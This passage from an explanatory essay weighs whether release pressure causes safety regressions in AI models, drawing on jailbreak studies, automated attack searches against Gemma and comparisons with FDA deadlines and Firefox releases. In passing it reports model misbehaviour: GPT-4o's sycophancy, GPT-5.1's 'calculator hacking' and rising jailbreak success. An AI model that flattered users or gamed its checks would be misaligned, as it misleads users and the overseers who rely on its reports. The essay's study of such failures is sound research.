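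Chance alone could easily produce a five-to-four split among the nine families. But two of the rises were large, at 22.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok and 14.9 for OpenAI's GPT, and neither 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. If no family had really changed, the chance of two or more such rises would be only about 2 per cent, so at least one of these regressions is probably real.

Other tests of the same companies' models gave different results. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight releases in two phases, the success rate of attempts to draw out harmful answers rose by 8 per cent for GPT models and 10 per cent for Anthropic's Claude models, but fell for the Pixtral and Qwen families. The rise for GPT came from attacks that combined text with other media, while text-only attacks became slightly less successful. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large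 Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that newer models committed fewer violations overall when controlling a robotic health attendant, and that both GPT and Claude improved steadily.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) examines the security of the code that models write. In all seven model families studied, the newest version produced working, secure code more often than the first. But the newest proprietary models got worse at avoiding one weakness, in which a program reads memory outside the allowed limits. Comparing only the first and newest versions would also hide any decline that a developer later fixed.

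Google's open Gemma models show such a decline. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes software that invents attacks and improves the ones that work. The attacks succeeded 19.0 per cent of the time on Gemma 2, 33.7 per cent on Gemma 3 and 12.3 per cent on Gemma 4. The researchers ran the software only three times per model, so they treat the results as showing the direction of change and not its exact size, but Gemma 3 did the worst of the three in every run.

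They also found that attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another, with success rates between 1.4 and 7.9 per cent. A developer that only replayed its old attacks could therefore have concluded that Gemma 3 was safe, when a new search would have shown that it was easier to attack than Gemma 2. Fast automated tests can miss such a regression even when the developer runs all of them.

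Declines on particular tests thus seem fairly common, even in model families that are improving overall. These studies measure regressions, but to link them to shortened testing, researchers would need to know how long each developer tested each model.

### Regressions per release and per month

People who say that regressions are becoming more frequent may mean that a larger share of releases make something worse, or that users encounter more regressions each year. Only the first trend would suggest that testing has got worse.

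Suppose one release in four contains a serious regression. A developer that makes 4 releases a year will average one regression a year. If it moves to 12 releases and tests each one as well as before, it will average three. The chance of a year with no regression falls from 32 to 3 per cent, so the developer will look much less careful even though its testing is just as good.

Users may not spend more time with a faulty model even if regressions become more frequent. If every regression lasts until the next release, the developer with 4 releases a year has one faulty version in service for three months, and the developer with 12 has three faulty versions in service for one month each. The total is three months in both cases. This total may matter more than the number of regressions when harm builds up slowly, as with reliance on a flattering chatbot. But three separate failures may be worse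 than one long one if the harm can happen on the first day, as with dangerous medical advice.

Faster releases could help users if developers used them to fix earlier mistakes. But a fix requires further training, which can cause new regressions.

### How little the record can prove

GPT-4o's updates are among the better documented. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released "five major updates" to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it had just withdrawn one update for sycophancy. One withdrawal in five is a rate of 20 per cent, but with only five updates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval).

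OpenAI's wording is unclear about whether the five updates include the withdrawn one. If they don't, the withdrawal rate is one in six, with an interval from about 0.4 to 64 per cent. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so counting regressions instead of withdrawals would give two in five, with an interval from about 5 to 85 per cent.

Comparing hurried releases with unhurried ones takes far more data. Suppose that 20 per cent of unhurried releases and 40 per cent of hurried ones contain a regression. By the standard formula for comparing two failure rates, a study would need about 78 releases in each group, or about 160 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, to calculate how often eight leading developers advance on a set of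 benchmarks. Each developer's typical interval between advances was between 2.57 and 4.75 months. If each advance counts as a release, the eight developers together make between 20 and 37 releases a year, and would need between four and eight years to make 160.

Including smaller updates would speed up the count, but developers publish much less about them. Waiting longer is also a problem, because the models and the tests would change a great deal before the count was complete. Even a doubled rate of regressions, which would be a serious failure of testing, could therefore go unnoticed in the public record for years.

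### Ways to measure release pressure

Researchers would also have to decide which releases were hurried. Each of the obvious measures captures something different.

| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the developer's last release | The pace of releases, from public dates | A short gap may mean a small change, or several teams working in parallel |
| A rival's recent launch | Pressure from outside the company | Developers may hurry before a launch they expect |
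| A launch date set before the test results are in | How costly a delay would be | Outsiders usually learn of it only through leaks or lawsuits |
| How often the lead changes hands on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities | How close the race is across the industry | It gives every developer the same value at any one time |

A fixed release date is the most direct sign of pressure. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o in May 2024, when it sent out party invitations before testing began. But researchers who relied on leaks would collect such dates mainly from companies whose employees talk to journalists.

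Changes of leader are easy to count but hard to interpret. If two models have almost the same score, a small revision to the index can change the leader even though nothing has changed at either company. Frequent releases also give the lead more chances to change. Lead changes would therefore probably correlate with regressions per month even if pressure had no effect on testing, because both rise with the number of releases. Comparing lead changes with regressions per release would avoid this problem.

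*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people's choices in a laboratory race game depended on their position, what their opponent did and who gained early momentum. These findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. Every version of the game included a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take fewer risks without one. The players also bore the risks they took, whereas a company that launches a faulty chatbot passes much of the harm to its users.

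Release pressure could also make regressions less frequent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome of competition, so competition's effect on safety has to be established in each setting. A developer that has just lost business over a bad update has a reason to test the next one more carefully, even if a rival is ahead. This may partly explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model would have followed GPT-6 Astra within about two months, which is heavy pressure when measured by days between releases.

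### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

GPT-5.2 is the clearest recent example of a launch under pressure. In November 2025, Google introduced Gemini 3, which beat GPT-5 on some standard tests. According to *A disputa pela supremacia na IA* (Wrede, 2026), Altman then declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and postpone other products. OpenAI moved up the launch of a reasoning model to early December, after the model had reportedly beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

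Wrede's account of the memo comes from two other publications, but the dates alone show a short gap and a recent launch by a rival. If pressure reliably caused regressions, we would expect to find them in GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 Instant was worse at resisting jailbreaks than its predecessor, while GPT-5.2 Thinking was better than its own. Both were released on the same day under the same code red, so pressure on the company can't by itself explain why one declined and the other improved. GPT-5.1 also had a regression, the calculator hacking that nobody noticed at launch, although there were no comparable reports of a rush to release it.

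Haste may better explain why OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 Instant before it had finished investigating the decline. But OpenAI had also launched o3 with an unexplained rise in invented answers, so it may simply have been willing to accept such results.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it tested GPT-5.2. OpenAI described its safety measures for the model as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but that statement doesn't cover testing time. The company could have brought the launch forward by dropping some planned training or features, without shortening the tests. The code red moved people from other products to ChatGPT, so the testers may even have had more help.

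### GPT-4 as a counterexample

OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4 for six months before its launch in March 2023, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) still found regressions from GPT-3.5. In *DecodingTrust*, they reported that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to prompts designed to mislead it. They suggested this was because GPT-4 followed instructions more precisely, including misleading ones.

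Months of testing therefore did not prevent a regression, but GPT-4 might have had more regressions if it had been tested for only a week. OpenAI's testers may also have known about this weakness and been unable to remove it without making the model less useful. *DecodingTrust* suggests that the weakness came from the same ability that made GPT-4 better at ordinary tasks. If so, testing alone could not have removed it.

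GPT-4 was also a much larger advance on GPT-3.5 than GPT-5.2 was on GPT-5.1. A large change can break more things, and developers may test it for longer for that reason. Comparing the two launches without accounting for this would make long testing look harmful.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

The size of the training change can distort the comparison in either direction. A developer that has fallen behind may make a large, risky change to catch up and have little time to test it. Hurried releases would then contain more regressions even if the lost testing time made no difference. But many quick releases are small updates, which probably break less than a new model generation does. If researchers group both kinds together, the two effects might cancel out and hide a real problem.

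Testing can also last longer because testers have found something wrong and a good developer gives them more time to investigate. Its most troubling models then get the longest testing windows. Hospitals have the same problem when they judge treatments, because the sickest patients often receive the most care and still do worse than others. If the developer cancels the launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, the model is left out of any count of releases, even though the process worked and testers found a regression.

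Running more tests also produces more apparent declines. Suppose a new model is exactly as good as the old one, and each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a clear decline. A developer that runs 10 independent tests has a 22 per cent chance of at least one false decline, and one that runs 40 has a 64 per cent chance. The more careful developer will look worse unless researchers adjust for the number of tests.

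Counting regressions from system cards also makes candid developers look worse. OpenAI published o3's rate of invented answers on the day it launched the model, so o3 counts as a regression. A developer that publishes no system card has no regressions in such a count. Researchers who used these counts could conclude that the most secretive developer had the safest releases.

A developer that changed its scoring rule between two releases could also create an apparent regression or hide a real one. The researchers who tested Gemma at first counted an attack as successful whenever the model failed to refuse. When they counted only harmful answers, they found that the earlier method had overstated harmful successes by a factor of two to three in their main test, and by six to sixteen when they tried attacks from one generation on another.

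### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Researchers have long studied drug approval deadlines, partly because one regulator makes many similar decisions and the harm often appears later in public records. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which agrees to review new drugs on a schedule. By 2008, the agency was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

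In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14 per cent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of others. They counted drugs that the FDA withdrew or gave a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA first replied publicly that it would not approve a drug before it was ready, and later pointed out errors in the data.

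Carpenter admitted that "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others.

The near-deadline drugs still had three times the rate of the others, but those rates are based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 18 percentage points. With so few cases, reclassifying four or five drugs can considerably change the result, and a count of AI regressions would be at least as sensitive to disputed cases.

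Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the work to a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested this may be because the deadlines cut short the final discussions, including those about warnings and how to manage a drug's risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had similarly little time to analyse the test results for GPT-4o.

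The finding remains in dispute. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that Carpenter and colleagues had left out obvious confounders and used data with clear errors. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so he had a reason to defend the agency. But Carpenter had already accepted some earlier corrections, so Nardinelli's criticism of the data can't be dismissed on that ground.

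### Drugs approved in December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates that were not official deadlines. Across several countries, regulators issued 18.64 per cent of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. With controls for disease and year, drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hurry to clear their desks before the end of the year.

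They also used national holidays as a check. Approvals surged before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and drugs approved that week had more adverse reports in the United States but not in the European Union. Properties of the drugs themselves would not easily explain this pattern. December drugs had even more adverse reports in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. In the United States, a 9-percentage-point rise in December's share of the year's approvals went with a 10 per cent rise in reports per drug.

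Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a lenient review. The evidence is still limited because doctors and patients report adverse effects unevenly. With the fullest controls, the American result for December was only weakly significant, although the European one was stronger. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how many patients benefited from getting these drugs sooner.

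The method is the most useful lesson for AI. A calendar date is unrelated to how risky a particular drug is, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of rushing from the effect of a difficult case. A rival's model launch could serve the same purpose if the developer did not expect it.

The drug results are harder to apply to AI. The FDA judges other companies' products on a schedule it can't freely change, whereas an AI developer judges its own model and can choose the launch date. That gives the developer a stronger reason to approve the model but also more freedom to delay it. A drug's formula doesn't normally change while regulators review it, but a model may go through several checkpoints during testing. The drug studies also measure harm rather than regression, since few of these drugs were new versions of older ones that had worked acceptably.

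### Firefox's move to rapid releases

In March 2011, Mozilla switched from releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser about once a year to releasing one every six weeks, partly because Google's Chrome was drawing users away with frequent releases. This is closer to the AI case because the developer was responding to a rival and each version replaced the last.

Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, compared versions from before and after the switch to rapid releases. They counted only bugs linked to crashes and divided each version's total by the days until the next version, so they measured bugs per day, not bugs per release. They found no significant difference in bugs or crashes per day. But the newer versions crashed sooner, after a median of 360 seconds of use instead of 660. Developers fixed bugs faster but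 fixed a smaller share of them, because they left the harder ones for later versions.

The schedule may not have caused the change in crash times. One Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the company had made several other big changes around the same time, including work on memory use and speed. Another suspected that the cause was problems with combining separate teams' work, much as combined changes may have caused the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

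Firefox also shows why the gap between releases is a poor measure of testing time. Mozilla released a new version every six weeks, but each version first spent at least 18 weeks in three pre-release channels, six in each, so several versions were always in testing at once. About 100,000 people used the first channel, a million the second and 10 million the third. An AI developer could also release a model every month and test each for three months, if it had enough staff and was willing to launch models that were no longer its newest.

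In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues studied 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests. After the move to rapid releases, the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, although fewer people took part. Testers concentrated on a smaller set of tests and fewer kinds of computer, and repeated more of the same tests from one version to the next. This let them test the features and regressions that seemed riskiest more thoroughly, but it made the testing less varied.

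A narrower set of tests is good at catching old failures that return but often misses new ones. An AI developer that also narrowed its tests under pressure could run more of them than ever and still miss more regressions. OpenAI's stored prompts had a similar weakness because they came from known problems.

AI developers lack two advantages that Mozilla has with Firefox. The browser can automatically send Mozilla a report when it crashes, but flattery from a chatbot triggers no such report. Mozilla could also switch off an unfinished feature until the next version. An AI developer can't remove flattery from a trained model as cleanly, because training spreads each behaviour through the whole system. The developer has to change the model's instructions, train it again or go back to an earlier version.

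### A study for AI models

A useful study of AI releases would begin with records that developers already have. For each release and each cancelled candidate, researchers would need the dates of the final checkpoint and the launch, the hours testers worked in between, and some measure of how much the training had changed. They would also need the date on which the developer learned of each problem, to distinguish the failures that testers missed from the ones that managers accepted.

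Researchers should then measure regressions themselves instead of relying on system cards. They could run one large set of tests on each model and its predecessor, without telling the people who judge the answers which releases were rushed. Some of the tests should be secret so that developers cannot train for them. Using the same tests for every developer would remove the advantage that secretive developers have in a simple count of reported regressions.

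Researchers could use rivals' surprise launches, as Cohen and colleagues used the calendar, to separate the effects of haste from those of large training changes. They would include only models whose final checkpoint existed when the rival launched, so the developer could not have responded with a bigger training change. They would then compare models released ahead of schedule with similar models released on schedule.

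A developer could get stronger evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns each routine update either the usual testing time with the final checkpoint or two extra weeks. Random assignment would tend to spread large changes and difficult models evenly between the groups. No update would get less testing than it does now, so the experiment would be hard to object to on safety grounds.

The experiment would need fewer releases if researchers measured how much each model declined, not just whether it did. If they recorded only whether it did, they would need about 80 releases in each group to detect a rise from 20 to 40 per cent in the share of models that declined. If they scored the size of the decline, they could detect a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how much releases usually vary, with about 16 in each group. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation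 would take about 63.

Researchers could learn something from even a few releases by giving testers a full month with each model and recording the day they found each problem. If testers found most problems in the first three days, extra weeks would add little. If they were still finding serious problems in the fourth week, a launch after one week would have released the model with those problems undetected.

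| View | When testers find problems during the month | Regressions that outsiders find later |
|---|---|---|
| Short testing lets failures through | Many in the later weeks | More in hurried releases |
| Automation has made testing fast enough | Nearly all in the first days | Few, whether hurried or not |
| The important tests are missing | Nearly all in the first days | Many, whether hurried or not |
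| Managers accept known problems | At any time | Many, but already in the developer's records at launch |

The second and third views predict the same pattern during the month, so to prove its case a developer would need the outsiders' results as well as evidence that its testers had stopped finding problems. Testers who know they have a month may work more slowly at first, so some should have to deliver their conclusions after a week and then continue.

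The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 are well placed to collect these dates, if their agreements let them publish the results. Other researchers can already do part of this work by running the same new tests on successive versions of older models that developers still offer.
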